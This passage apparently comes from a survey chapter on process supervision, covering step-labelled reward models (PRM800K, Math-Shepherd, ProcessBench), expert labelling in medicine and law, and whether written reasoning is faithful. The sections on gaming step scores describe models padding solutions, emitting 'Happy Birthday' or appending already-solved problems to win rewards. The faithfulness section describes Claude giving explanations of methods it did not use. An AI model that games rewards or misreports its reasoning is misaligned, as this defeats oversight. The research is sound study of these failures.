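Both kinds of feedback led to similar answers, but feedback on steps led to sounder working. Most of that feedback was worked solutions written by people, not marks on the model's attempts. Only the process reward model in the last row used people's marks, and its lead over the outcome reward model is well within the noise. The outcome model had trained only on whether answers were right, yet it agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time and with the answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model to learn than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where a bad step, such as manipulating a user, can help to earn a high rating.

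Marking the steps in even grade-school math solutions took skill. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed a test that required them to find the first mistake in three out of four solutions. The researchers later dropped the ratings of four who passed. The others agreed very closely on where a solution first went wrong, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.915, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. When raters judged whether the steps behind a right answer were sound, kappa was only 0.34. That figure overstates their disagreement, because kappa tends to be low when nearly every case belongs in one category, and the raters still agreed 87% of the time. But Uesato and colleagues also found that mistakes behind right answers, which an answer key cannot catch, are subtler.

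### Collecting the labels

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, GPT-4, and far more labels. Their problems came from MATH, a collection of competition questions. Labellers read the model's solutions one step at a time and gave each step one of three marks:

- **Positive:** the step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and it makes progress.
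- **Neutral:** the step meets the same standard but makes no progress.
- **Negative:** anything else.

Labellers had the final answer but no reference solution. A reference solution might have biased them towards one way of solving the problem. In the main phase, they stopped labelling a solution at the first negative step. To join this phase, they had to match the researchers' marks on at least 75% of 30 screening questions.

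Under the full instructions, a step had to be more than correct to earn the top mark. It had to be something a smart person might reasonably try, even if it turned out to be the wrong direction, and the labeller had to be able to verify it in about 30 seconds. Labellers could look up a theorem with a quick web search, but a step that needed pencil and paper to check counted as bad, because the model had not explained it well enough. In a problem about the last digit of $2^{10000}$, working out the first few powers of 2 was good, but continuing became stalling somewhere between $2^6$ and $2^{10}$, and each labeller decided where. The instructions therefore left room for tacit judgement, but only about steps that a labeller could check quickly.

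Labels on obvious mistakes do little to improve a reward model, so Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers "convincing wrong-answer" solutions. The current process reward model rated these solutions highly even though their final answers were wrong, so it must have scored at least one step incorrectly. The researchers collected labels in ten rounds and retrained the model between rounds. In a simulation with a large reward model in place of the labellers, choosing solutions in a similar way made training about 2.6 times as data-efficient. The method needs an answer key, so it would not work for thirty-year forecasts.

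The test was best-of-N selection, in which GPT-4 wrote N solutions to a problem, a reward model chose the one it rated highest, and a computer checked its final answer. With up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the process reward model picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and it fell further behind the process model as N grew. On 234 questions from new exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

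The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison using identical ones. Training on step labels gave better results at every dataset size. But a large reward model supplied the labels in that comparison, so it shows the value of knowing where a mistake is, not the skill of human labellers. Lightman and colleagues also did not use the reward model to train GPT-4, so it is unclear how well the labels would resist reward hacking. Using the reward model to search through 1,860 solutions tests this only mildly. On the easiest problems, the outcome model's choices got slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, while the process model's choices did not.

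OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) described its result as a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better, "at least in the math domain". It added that nobody knew how far the result would extend to other subjects.

Both experiments are now dated. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, already counted PRM800K's problems among those that had become less challenging for recent models, and by 2026 neither GSM8K nor MATH distinguishes the leading models. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe how training has shifted from people judging individual outputs to rewards that a computer can check, such as a known answer or a program that passes its tests. They note that human evaluation costs more as reasoning traces get longer. PRM800K is still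 useful evidence about which steps people can judge.

### How one doubtful step sinks a solution

A process reward model gives each step a probability of being correct. To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied these probabilities together:

$$S = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Suppose a routine solution has five steps and the model gives each one 0.98. Its score is $0.98^5 \approx 0.90$. A second solution has four steps at 0.99 and one at 0.55, so its score is $0.99^4 \times 0.55 \approx 0.53$. The step at 0.55 might be a mistake, or it might be a sound leap that resembles steps labellers marked as bad because they could not follow them. If it is a sound leap, the second solution may be the better mathematics, yet it scores much lower. The routine solution would still score higher even if it had 31 steps at 0.98.

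Scoring each solution by its weakest step would not help, since a solution scored 0.55 would still rank below one scored 0.98. Lightman and colleagues tried this rule and got almost the same accuracy, 77.6%.

How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. In best-of-N selection, passing over the solution with the leap does no harm if the routine solution is also right, because only the final answer counts. It does harm if the routine solution contains an unnoticed mistake, or if every right solution to a hard problem needs such a leap. If the developer trains a model on the scores, the model will learn to avoid such leaps.

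In mathematics, a model can fix this by writing the leap out in full. If three short steps at 0.98 replace the step at 0.55, the score rises to $0.99^4 \times 0.98^3 \approx 0.90$, the same as the routine solution's. Counting unexplained steps as bad encourages this, and the rule is reasonable for mathematics because people can break nearly any valid leap into smaller valid steps. The nurses who sensed that a baby was developing an infection could not at first have broken their judgment into steps, so under this rule it would have counted as bad even though it was right.

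### Valid steps and promising steps

Mathematics also suits step labels because two mathematicians who disagree about whether a line follows from the lines before it can usually settle the question by filling in the details. Most work has no comparable standard for judging a step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts mathematics with AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions. Whether a single action was correct is often unclear, so developers have to estimate this from the outcome.

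A valid step may not help solve the problem. Lightman and colleagues give the example of simplifying $\tan 100° + 4 \sin 100°$. A student can apply one valid trigonometric identity after another without making progress. GPT-4 reached the answer, $-\sqrt{3}$, in about one in a thousand attempts, because it is hard to choose the identities that help. The process reward model recognised a correct solution when GPT-4 produced one. This required telling valid lines from invalid ones, but not choosing in advance which identity to try.

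Mathematicians rely heavily on tacit judgement to choose which step to try. Experience makes one substitution look hopeful and another look messy, often before they can say why. PRM800K's labels reflect a little of this judgement, because labellers had to decide whether a step made progress and whether a sensible person would try it. The decision about progress hardly affected the results. The reward model chose a right answer 78.2% of the time when Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as good, and 77.4% when they counted them as bad. The decision might matter more for guiding a half-finished solution than for choosing among finished ones. PRM800K is strong evidence that people can recognise valid steps, but weak evidence that they can recognise promising ones.

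Some inspired steps are easy to recognise all the same. In another of the examples, GPT-4 had to factor $x^4 + 4$ and used the Sophie Germain identity:

$$x^4 + 4 = (x^2 + 2x + 2)(x^2 - 2x + 2)$$

Few students would think of this step, but any of them can check it by multiplying out the right-hand side. A labeller can therefore mark it correctly even if they could never have solved the problem.

*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) pointed out that earlier work had not formally defined a correct step, and proposed that a step is correct if at least one correct solution contains it. This definition doesn't separate valid steps from promising ones either, because a correct solution can contain a true but pointless remark. It also assumes that a solution with any incorrect step ends in a wrong answer, and the man with the face masks is a counterexample.

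### What a proof checker verifies

Proof checkers are the extreme case of a public standard. Lean, the best known, is a programming language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer can test every step against fixed rules of logic. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) gives a tiny proof in this style that if A is true, then B implies A. The proof names the reason for each line.

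1. Assume A.
2. Assume B as well.
3. A is true, by line 1.
4. So B implies A, by lines 2 and 3.

Applying the rule behind line 4 once more completes the proof. A checker can confirm this without an expert or any information about what A and B stand for. It would also accept an extra line stating "A or B", which follows from line 1 but contributes nothing to the proof.

The same would be true of a proof at the frontier of research. Suppose an AI system settles a famous conjecture with a proof of several thousand lines, and mathematicians later find a much shorter one. Lean can confirm that every step of the long proof is valid, but it can't identify which steps contain the main idea or which ones the shorter proof omits.

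Lean also cannot check whether the formal statement means what people intended, so someone has to read at least that statement. Within these limits, Lean can replace the human labeller, and *LeanPRM* (2026) uses it to produce step labels for proofs written in ordinary language.

### Olympiad problems and the human ceiling

Human labelling gets much harder as the problems get harder. Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench to test whether models can find the first error in a solution, and recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics to mark 3,400 solutions by 12 language models. The annotators did not have to solve the problems themselves, but they hesitated whenever they were unsure how to approach one. The researchers eventually gave them reference solutions, something OpenAI had deliberately not given its own labellers.

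Three annotators marked each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. The researchers threw out about 30% of the solutions, nearly all because no three of the five annotators gave the same verdict. The table covers only the remaining solutions, so it overstates how often annotators agreed.

| Problem set | First three agreed, flawed solutions | First three agreed, sound solutions | Right answers with flawed working |
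|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

Solution length explains some of the fall in agreement. Flawed solutions averaged 5.3 steps in GSM8K and 8.6 in Omni-MATH, which gave annotators more places to disagree about where the first error was. But agreement also fell on the harder problems for sound solutions, where annotators only had to agree that nothing was wrong.

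The last column shows why steps are still worth labelling. On the hardest problems, more than half of the right answers from these 2024 models came from flawed working, and grading only the final answers would have rewarded all of them. So as problems get harder, step labels become more necessary as well as more difficult to provide.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* that projects such as PRM800K treat labellers as infallible, and that this assumption fails once a model reasons better than the people marking it. An ordinary labeller will struggle to tell a subtle error from a correct but unfamiliar step. The reward model will then penalise sound reasoning that its labellers could not follow, which imposes a "human ceiling" on any model that learns from it.

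The survey does not measure this effect, but PRM800K's instructions make it plausible, because they told labellers to mark down anything they could not verify quickly. The ceiling may still be higher than the phrase suggests, because it depends on what labellers can check, and in mathematics they can often check far more than they could have discovered. Reference solutions raise the ceiling, and so does making the model spell out the steps it skips. It would be lowest for a long argument of a new kind, where the labeller has no reference solution and cannot easily tell which steps need spelling out.

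Scores on ProcessBench give a rough idea of how well training on PRM800K's labels generalises. The survey reports F1 scores, which combine a model's accuracy on flawed and sound solutions. A reward model trained on PRM800K scored 62.6 on MATH problems, which resemble its training data, and 44.3 on Omni-MATH. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model that was only prompted to criticise the solutions, scored 82.4 on Omni-MATH. The reward model therefore fell far short of what people could recognise. But human annotators also wrote the benchmark's answers, so a model that correctly flagged an error they had all missed would be marked wrong.

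The survey recommends that people manage tools such as Lean instead of checking steps themselves, and judge whether the work serves its purpose. This is already practical in mathematics, but medicine and law have no equivalent of Lean, so someone still has to decide what counts as a good step.

### Step labels in medicine and law

The most direct test outside mathematics is in medicine. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, had language models insert 14 kinds of error into correct chains of reasoning about medical exam questions and published cases. One altered chain contains a made-up blood test result, relies on it for several steps and still reaches the right diagnosis. Eighty-six physicians from leading Chinese hospitals then reviewed the step labels. On a sample of 5,763 steps that two physicians marked independently, they agreed 84.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.69.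 This is respectable agreement, although planted errors are probably easier to spot than a model's own.

A reward model trained on labels the physicians had reviewed caught 6.55 percentage points more of the faulty steps than one trained without the review, and it raised false alarms on 2.1% of sound chains, down from 5.6%. Reward models trained on mathematics missed most of the clinical errors. The physicians evidently recognised something that neither the models inserting the errors nor training in mathematics had supplied.

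Even the medical reward model missed nearly half of the errors where a chain skipped a prerequisite, and about a third of those where it left out a safety check. Omissions were also the main fault in the surgeons' teaching. They may be hard to learn from step labels because labellers mark only the steps that are written down, so a missing allergy check gets no label. Adding examples of such errors to the training data helped, especially with safety checks.

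This project could have filtered out tacit knowledge, because the researchers accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it. They dropped 1,600 of the 14,982 candidate questions whose corrections failed this vote. Some of those corrections were surely mistakes, but others may have identified problems that the models could not detect, which is where a developer most needs a physician's labels.

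Researchers have collected many labels on legal reasoning, but most don't mark steps as good or bad. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning*, assembled 59,771 labels from 1,389 official Chinese decisions on insider trading. A professor and two doctoral students designed a template for the stages of such a decision. Trained law students filled it in for about the first 900 cases, and experts then reviewed a language model's work on the whole set. The students agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.832, where 1 is perfect agreement, as with kappa. But they were extracting dates, sums and findings that officials had already written down, and did not have to judge the reasoning.

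Agreement was lower when the task needed more interpretation. For *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023), senior law students decided which style of legal reasoning a passage used, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.63. They found the definitions clear but had difficulty telling whether a given paragraph fitted one. This is an example of the gap between a stated rule and its application, which Ryle described in 1945.

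More recent legal projects give experts a smaller part in judging steps. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026), a language model scores the reasoning, and three legal experts rate a sample of 200 cases to see whether they agree with it. The guidelines for long answers in *LegalRewardBench* (2026) tell annotators to judge mainly the final output and compare the reasoning only when two outputs are close in quality. None of these projects trained a model on lawyers' verdicts about individual steps, so we don't yet know whether PRM800K's success would carry over to law.

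Yu and colleagues tested the effect of stating experts' steps in advance by giving language models an outline of how legal experts work through an insider trading case, from how the inside information arose to the penalty. The outline had mixed effects. Asking the models to plan their own steps improved their reasoning more consistently, even though one of the two measures was how closely that reasoning matched the experts' template. The outline was only six short phrases, while the template recorded an average of 43 details for each decision, so the outline contained much less than the experts had put into words.

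## Step labels without human experts

PRM800K's labels covered only about 12,000 problems, and marking steps by hand gets slower and more expensive as the problems get harder. Since 2023, researchers have therefore tried to get step labels from computers. Most methods work back from a known final answer, and some recent ones rely only on another model's ratings. If such methods worked in every subject, tacit expertise would hardly limit process supervision, because nobody would have to recognise a good step, let alone explain what makes it good.

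### Scoring a step by what follows it

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its "potential to deduce the correct answer". To score the third step of a solution, for example, they kept the first three steps, had a language model finish the solution eight times, and compared the eight answers with the answer key. If $c$ of the $N$ completions end correctly, the step's score is

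$$\frac{c}{N}$$

so six right answers out of eight give 0.75. To train their reward model, however, they used a cruder label, which counts a step as good if even one completion ends correctly. A step with one success in eight therefore got the same mark as a step with six. They found that the choice made little difference to how well the reward model picked solutions.

The method labelled about 440,000 solutions without human markers. Training a small model, Mistral-7B, on the resulting step scores raised its accuracy on the MATH competition problems from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% using an outcome reward model. With four completions per step, the cruder labels matched the researchers' own marks on 86% of 160 steps from grade-school problems. Agreement fell with more completions.

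The cruder label got worse with more completions because a wrong step can still lead to a right answer. In the face-mask problem from DeepMind's study, a model that has just written "there are 2 days in a day" will probably go on to double six and get 12, which is correct, so the false step would score close to 1. In other cases the model corrects its mistake. Suppose it does so one time in ten after a certain wrong step. At least one of four completions will then end correctly 34% of the time, and at least one of eight 57% of the time. Since one correct ending is enough for the cruder label to count the step as correct, extra completions make that error more likely.

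The opposite error affects sound steps that are hard to continue from. GPT-4 simplified $\tan 100° + 4 \sin 100°$ correctly in about one attempt in a thousand. If an excellent first step raised that rate tenfold, to one in a hundred, all eight completions would still fail 92% of the time, and the method would label the step as bad.

A score based on sampled completions measures how likely one particular model is to succeed from a given point. PRM800K captured very little of mathematicians' feel for which steps are promising, whereas completions measure promise directly, without anyone having to explain it. But they measure it only for the model that writes them, which may be too weak to make use of a deep idea.

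### The Qwen team's comparison

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, first tried to build a reward model from sampled labels, with disappointing results. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, they compared these labels with two alternatives. They trained the same small model on four sets of labels and tested how well it found errors on ProcessBench and how often it chose a right answer from eight solutions.

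| Source of step labels | Solutions | F1, all problems | F1, olympiad problems | Right answer chosen from eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 7.7 | 64.3% |
| Completions (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| Judgement of a larger model (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

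Human labels worked best for finding errors, even though there were the fewest of them. The two middle rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same solutions and differ only in the labels. The human labels may have had some advantage because people also wrote ProcessBench's answers. On olympiad problems, the model trained on Qwen's sampled labels found the first error in only 12% of flawed solutions and wrongly faulted 46% of sound ones, as one would expect if its training data contained both kinds of error.

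Math-Shepherd's data came last on both tests. The other three sets of labels rank in the opposite order when the test is choosing from eight solutions, but the differences are small, and a simple majority vote scored 66.2%, better than all four. Zhang and colleagues explain that models often reach right answers through flawed working. When only the final answer counts, accepting such working doesn't lower a reward model's score, but correctly rejecting it may. This helps explain why Wang and colleagues, who tested their labels by final answers, reported that the labels beat PRM800K on competition problems.

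As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where completions and the larger model agreed on the first wrong step. A reward model trained on the remaining 40% or so of the data found errors about as well as one trained on the full set of model-judged labels. *SCAN* (2025) also treats mistakes in sampled labels as noise to remove, and tries to reduce the large amount of computation the completions require. Cleaning helps with random mistakes, but a sound step that is too hard for the model to continue from will be marked wrong however often the model tries.

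### Why DeepSeek abandoned step rewards

DeepSeek, the Chinese company where several of the Math-Shepherd researchers worked, did without process reward models when it trained R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. The DeepSeek-R1 paper lists them among its unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons:

1. In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a step.
2. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Models do not label steps well enough, and human labelling does not scale.
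3. A model that scores steps leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing and complicates the whole process.

The first reason is at least partly about tacit knowledge. Somebody has to decide where one step ends and the next begins, and skilled work may not divide neatly, as with the translator who needs whole sentences. The second reason combines two problems. Human labelling would be too slow and expensive even if every labeller could explain every mark, so that problem doesn't depend on tacit knowledge. Poor labels from models do involve tacit knowledge if the models miss what experts would recognise, as happened with the clinical errors that physicians caught in MedPRMBench. Reward hacking is a separate problem, since it would arise even with a perfectly explicit standard.

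The paper also argues that human examples of reasoning can hold a model back by confining it to the ways people think. This goes further than the worry about tacit knowledge, because even a complete written record of how experts reason would limit a model if better methods exist that no expert uses, as Move 37 suggests for Go. DeepSeek trained a first version, R1-Zero, without human examples of reasoning, rewarding it mainly for right answers to problems that a computer could check. R1-Zero learned to go back over its own work and try other approaches. But its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek started training the final R1 with thousands of readable examples.

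### How models game step scores

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, investigated why step rewards had worked so badly in training. They trained a reward model on PRM800K's human labels and used its scores to train other models on mathematics. Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that point on. Suppose a solution has three planning remarks that score 1 each, followed by a wrong calculation that scores −1. The first remark gets credit for $1 + 1 + 1 - 1 = 2$, so training encourages it, while discouraging the calculation, which gets −1. The models learned to talk about solving the problem without solving it, and training collapsed after about 25 updates.

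Cheng and colleagues then credited each step with the lowest score still to come. In the example, the planning remarks now get −1, like the calculation they led to. This kept training stable for much longer, but around update 270 the model began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model reads from left to right, so its scores could not reflect the fact that no solution would follow, and a polite remark contains no mistake. Similar reward hacking occurred in every experiment that used step scores alone. Supplying the right answers for about a tenth of the problems kept training stable and gave the best results, averaging 53.3% accuracy on five tests, compared with 49.3% for step scores alone and 48.3% for answers alone.

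Models can also pad their solutions, as Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found. One of the rewards they tried was

$$0.4 \times \frac{k}{n} + 0.6 \times y$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct according to the reward model, and $y$ is 1 if it judges the whole solution correct and 0 if not. A solution with two wrong steps out of 19 has a share of correct steps of 0.89. Adding 20 trivial steps raises this to 0.95 without fixing either mistake. During training, one problem that had taken the model 19 steps came to take 39, with simple additions spread over several lines. Another reward, which divided each step's score by the number of steps, had the opposite effect, and models put the whole solution into a single step. When the researchers did not restrict the format, models tacked an unrelated problem they could already solve onto the end of a failed attempt. The reward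 model gave full marks, while accuracy on real tests fell almost to zero.

These hacks are easy to spot once someone reads the output. Video editing is harder to judge, because each step can look like good practice. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a model to make film trailers by choosing shots, ordering them, trimming them and adding sound and transitions. One Gemini model scored each action. The finished trailer got a separate outcome score, based on comparison with the film's real trailer, a different Gemini model's rating, or both. Training lasted 50 updates.

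| Reward in training | Overall score | Score for sound and transitions | Tool calls per task | Runs cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Outcome and steps | 0.334 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Outcome and steps, steps faded out | 0.447 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

With a constant step reward, step scores kept rising after update 30 while outcome scores fell. The model had learned to inspect the footage and check its work, as a careful editor would, but it kept doing so until it hit the limit on its run and often delivered nothing.

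Zhao and colleagues solved most of this by fading the step reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. The early step rewards helped most with sound and transitions, the longest task, in which good and bad actions were thoroughly mixed. An outcome reward gives every action in a run the same credit, so it is a poor guide to which ones helped. The experiment used one small model and tested it on only six films, so the best time to fade the reward may well differ elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues also chose the timing by looking at where the two scores diverged, whereas a developer without an outcome score would have seen only the step reward going up.

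### A theorem about learning from totals

Step labels may not be needed when outcomes are available. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes is not fundamentally harder than learning from step labels. In their model, each step of a run has a true reward, and the outcome is the sum of those rewards. Process supervision reveals the reward for every step, whereas outcome supervision reveals only the total.

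Their method is to work out the step rewards from many totals, rather as one solves simultaneous equations. If step A followed by B earns 0.7, and A followed by C earns 0.4, then B is worth 0.3 more than C. With more data, the learner looks for the step rewards that best fit all the totals:

$$\hat{r} = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{\text{runs}} \Big( \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R \Big)^2$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in a run, $r(s_h, a_h)$ is the estimated reward for taking action $a_h$ in situation $s_h$, and $R$ is the observed total. The theorem says that, with high probability, the error in predicting how well any policy (a way of choosing actions) will do is at most of the order of

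$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(M/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of runs, $M$ is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. $C$ measures how well the data cover the policy. It is large if the policy often takes steps that are rare in the data.

The result requires that someone observe the total for every run, that the true reward function be among those the learner considers, and that $C$ not be too large. Earlier analyses had suggested that outcome supervision needs data covering whole runs, a requirement that can grow exponentially with their length. Jia and colleagues show that covering the individual steps is enough. Doubling the number of steps still requires eight times as many runs for the same guarantee, all else equal. The theorem concerns how much data is needed, and a practical training method may use its data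 less efficiently. Jia and colleagues suspect that this inefficiency explains any advantage step labels have had in experiments.

They also prove that rewarding a step by the chance of success after it, as with scores like Math-Shepherd's, can lead to a worse policy, but rewarding the change in that chance does not. For example, a step that leaves a 0.75 chance of success is good if the chance was 0.5 before it and bad if the chance was 0.9.

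None of this helps with a thirty-year forecast, because nobody has observed a total yet, so $n$ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. An expert's rating of the whole forecast could replace the total, but the method would then recover the steps that earn high ratings, which may differ from the steps that make forecasts accurate. Even when outcomes are known, the method can't detect errors that don't affect the total. If a trainer scores the face-mask problem by its answer, the claim that a day contains two days doesn't lower the score, and no amount of such data will show that the claim is wrong.

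### Newer methods with fewer labels

By 2026, researchers could get much better step judgements from outcomes than Math-Shepherd had. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) had a model read a solution, reason about it in writing, mark each step and then judge whether the final answer was right. Training rewarded the model only for getting that final judgement right. The idea is that the model has to check the steps to judge the answer correctly, so it should get better at checking them.

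With only 3,200 solutions, this method raised a small Qwen model's F1 on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2, close to the 87.9 of OpenAI's o1-mini. The model trained on PRM800K's human labels had scored 56.5, but it was built on an older base model, so the gap doesn't show that human labels are worse. A fairer comparison used another small Qwen model, which reached 77.7 with this method and 61.7 with *SCAN*'s cleaned-up completions. Without the written thinking, training improved the step marks by only 0.7 points.

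Fan and colleagues give a formula for when this should work:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side measures how much the written thinking $Z$ reveals about which steps are correct, $Y$, beyond what the model's first reading $R$ already contains. The first term on the right is how uncertain the outcome $D$ is after that first reading. The second grows with the model's error rate, $P_e$, as long as the model is right more often than wrong. The third is how uncertain the outcome would remain for someone who also knew which steps were correct. In mathematics this third term is close to zero, because correct steps lead to a correct answer. For a long-range forecast it would be large, since sound reasoning can still produce a wrong forecast, and the formula would then guarantee little or nothing.

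Results on AI agents fit this account. On a test of finding an agent's first error, the same training raised accuracy only from 43.7% to 49.1%. Agents often fail because they leave out an action or gather too little evidence, and in those cases no single step is clearly wrong. One older model also learned a shortcut, getting better at predicting whether the answer was right while its marks for individual steps got worse.

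Rahman and colleagues labeled steps without using known answers. A language model checked each solution 16 times, and the majority verdict on each step became its label. A reward model trained on these labels reached an F1 of 67.5, slightly above the 66.4 for one trained on labels from a checker that had been given the correct answer. Giving the checker the answer seems to have biased it, since it passed flawed steps when the solution's final answer was right and faulted sound ones when it was wrong. A small model trained with a related reward model, which also wrote out its reasons, averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% for training on known answers. The reward used only the overall verdict, not step scores, so the small model could not increase it by padding solutions. Rahman and colleagues tested the method only in mathematics.

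Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, used even less supervision. They inserted a plus sign after each step before a possible first error and a minus sign after the error, then measured the probability a language model assigned to those signs. They used the error position with the most probable signs as the label. Scoring several solutions together improved the results, and the trained reward model beat the same language model used directly as a judge by 8.5 to 13.3 points of F1. On olympiad problems, its F1 was only 39.8. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that it may lag behind the best supervised models at locating errors and that it needs a capable model to start from. In reinforcement learning, it was harder to game than a version trained on human labels, which collapsed within 50 updates on one model. On another model, reward hacking eventually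 occurred with both versions.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) relies on the answer key and uses step scores only when every answer the model gives to a problem is wrong. A common training method compares several answers to the same problem and encourages the better ones, so the model learns nothing from the answer key when all of them are wrong. If a model solves a problem one time in twenty, a group of eight answers will all be wrong 66% of the time. Using step scores only in these cases reduced reward hacking and improved average accuracy by about 20% for a small model and 12% for a larger one. However, Agrawal and colleagues also found that step scores track correctness less well on harder problems, which are the ones where this method uses them.

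### A right answer or another model's approval

Math-Shepherd and its successors label a step by whether it leads to a right answer, while methods that work without known answers label it by whether another model approves of it. Developers who use either kind of method no longer check whether an expert would endorse the step.

Judging steps by whether they lead to right answers is a good way around tacit knowledge when many right answers are available. Chick sexers learned in much the same way, by having their mistakes corrected, long before anyone showed them a diagram of the bead. The approach fails when the right answer never becomes known, or when a step matters for some reason other than reaching it. The made-up blood test in MedPRMBench still led to the right diagnosis, so completions from that false step could easily reach it too, and the step would score well. Skipping an allergy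 check would also usually not lower a step's score, since most patients are not allergic to the drug.

Asking another model to check the steps doesn't require known answers, and it is the only one of the two methods that a developer could apply to a thirty-year forecast today. It fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. Rahman and colleagues marked 788 steps themselves and found that a single check agreed with them on 76%. If the checker's mistakes were independent, a majority vote of 16 checks would be right about 98% of the time. The vote agreed with the researchers on only 89%, so the checker probably repeated many of its mistakes. Training can make this worse. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, it learned after about 150 updates to give the same wrong answer every time.

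Testing these methods still requires experts. Every F1 score on ProcessBench measures agreement with human annotators, and without their marks nobody would know that Math-Shepherd's labels were poor at locating errors. A developer who wanted a model to approve the steps of a policy analysis would need experts to mark at least a sample of those steps. The developer would learn little from comparing the model's marks with the experts' if the experts had never found out which of their own judgements were right.

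## Whether written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer

Step labels, whether from people or computers, apply to the text a model has written. A trainer who rewards good steps therefore assumes that the written steps are the model's reasoning, or close to it. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how accurately a reasoning trace reports what produced the answer. Skilled people often cannot report how they work, and experiments since 2023 have found that language models' written reasoning often doesn't show how they reached their answers.

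### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The model uses parallel paths. One estimates the sum at around 92, while another works out only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

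When asked how it got 95, Claude fluently describes a method it didn't use, the one children learn at school: 6 and 9 make 15, write the 5, carry the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do them "in its head" without such a guide. Nisbett and Wilson said much the same about how shoppers explain their choices. Chick sexers, by contrast, say they don't know how they decide.

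The researchers could check this because they could change the model's internal activity and see what happened to its answers, which an interviewer can't do with an expert. One component responds to a pair of numbers, one ending in 6 and the other in 9. It is also active in text with no obvious connection to arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of a journal that counts its volumes from 1959, where the model has to predict the year of publication. When the researchers replaced it with the component for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

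The example is weaker evidence against reasoning traces than it may seem, because Claude gave its explanation after answering. A language model writes a small piece of text at a time and reads everything it has written before adding the next piece. If Claude had written out the carrying first, the 5 and the 1 could have helped determine the answer.

Whether a model's written reasoning matches how it reached its answer depends on the problem. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found internal activity that matched the written step of taking the square root of 64. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of it. When given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that would lead to that answer.

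Even explanations given after the answer are sometimes right. The researchers told the model about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances and explained that the case looked like pre-eclampsia. Activity representing pre-eclampsia had appeared inside the model before it wrote the word, and when the researchers suppressed that activity, the model suggested asking about appetite instead. For a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain and gave a textbook list of reasons, but the researchers could not tell whether it had weighed the competing diagnoses at all.

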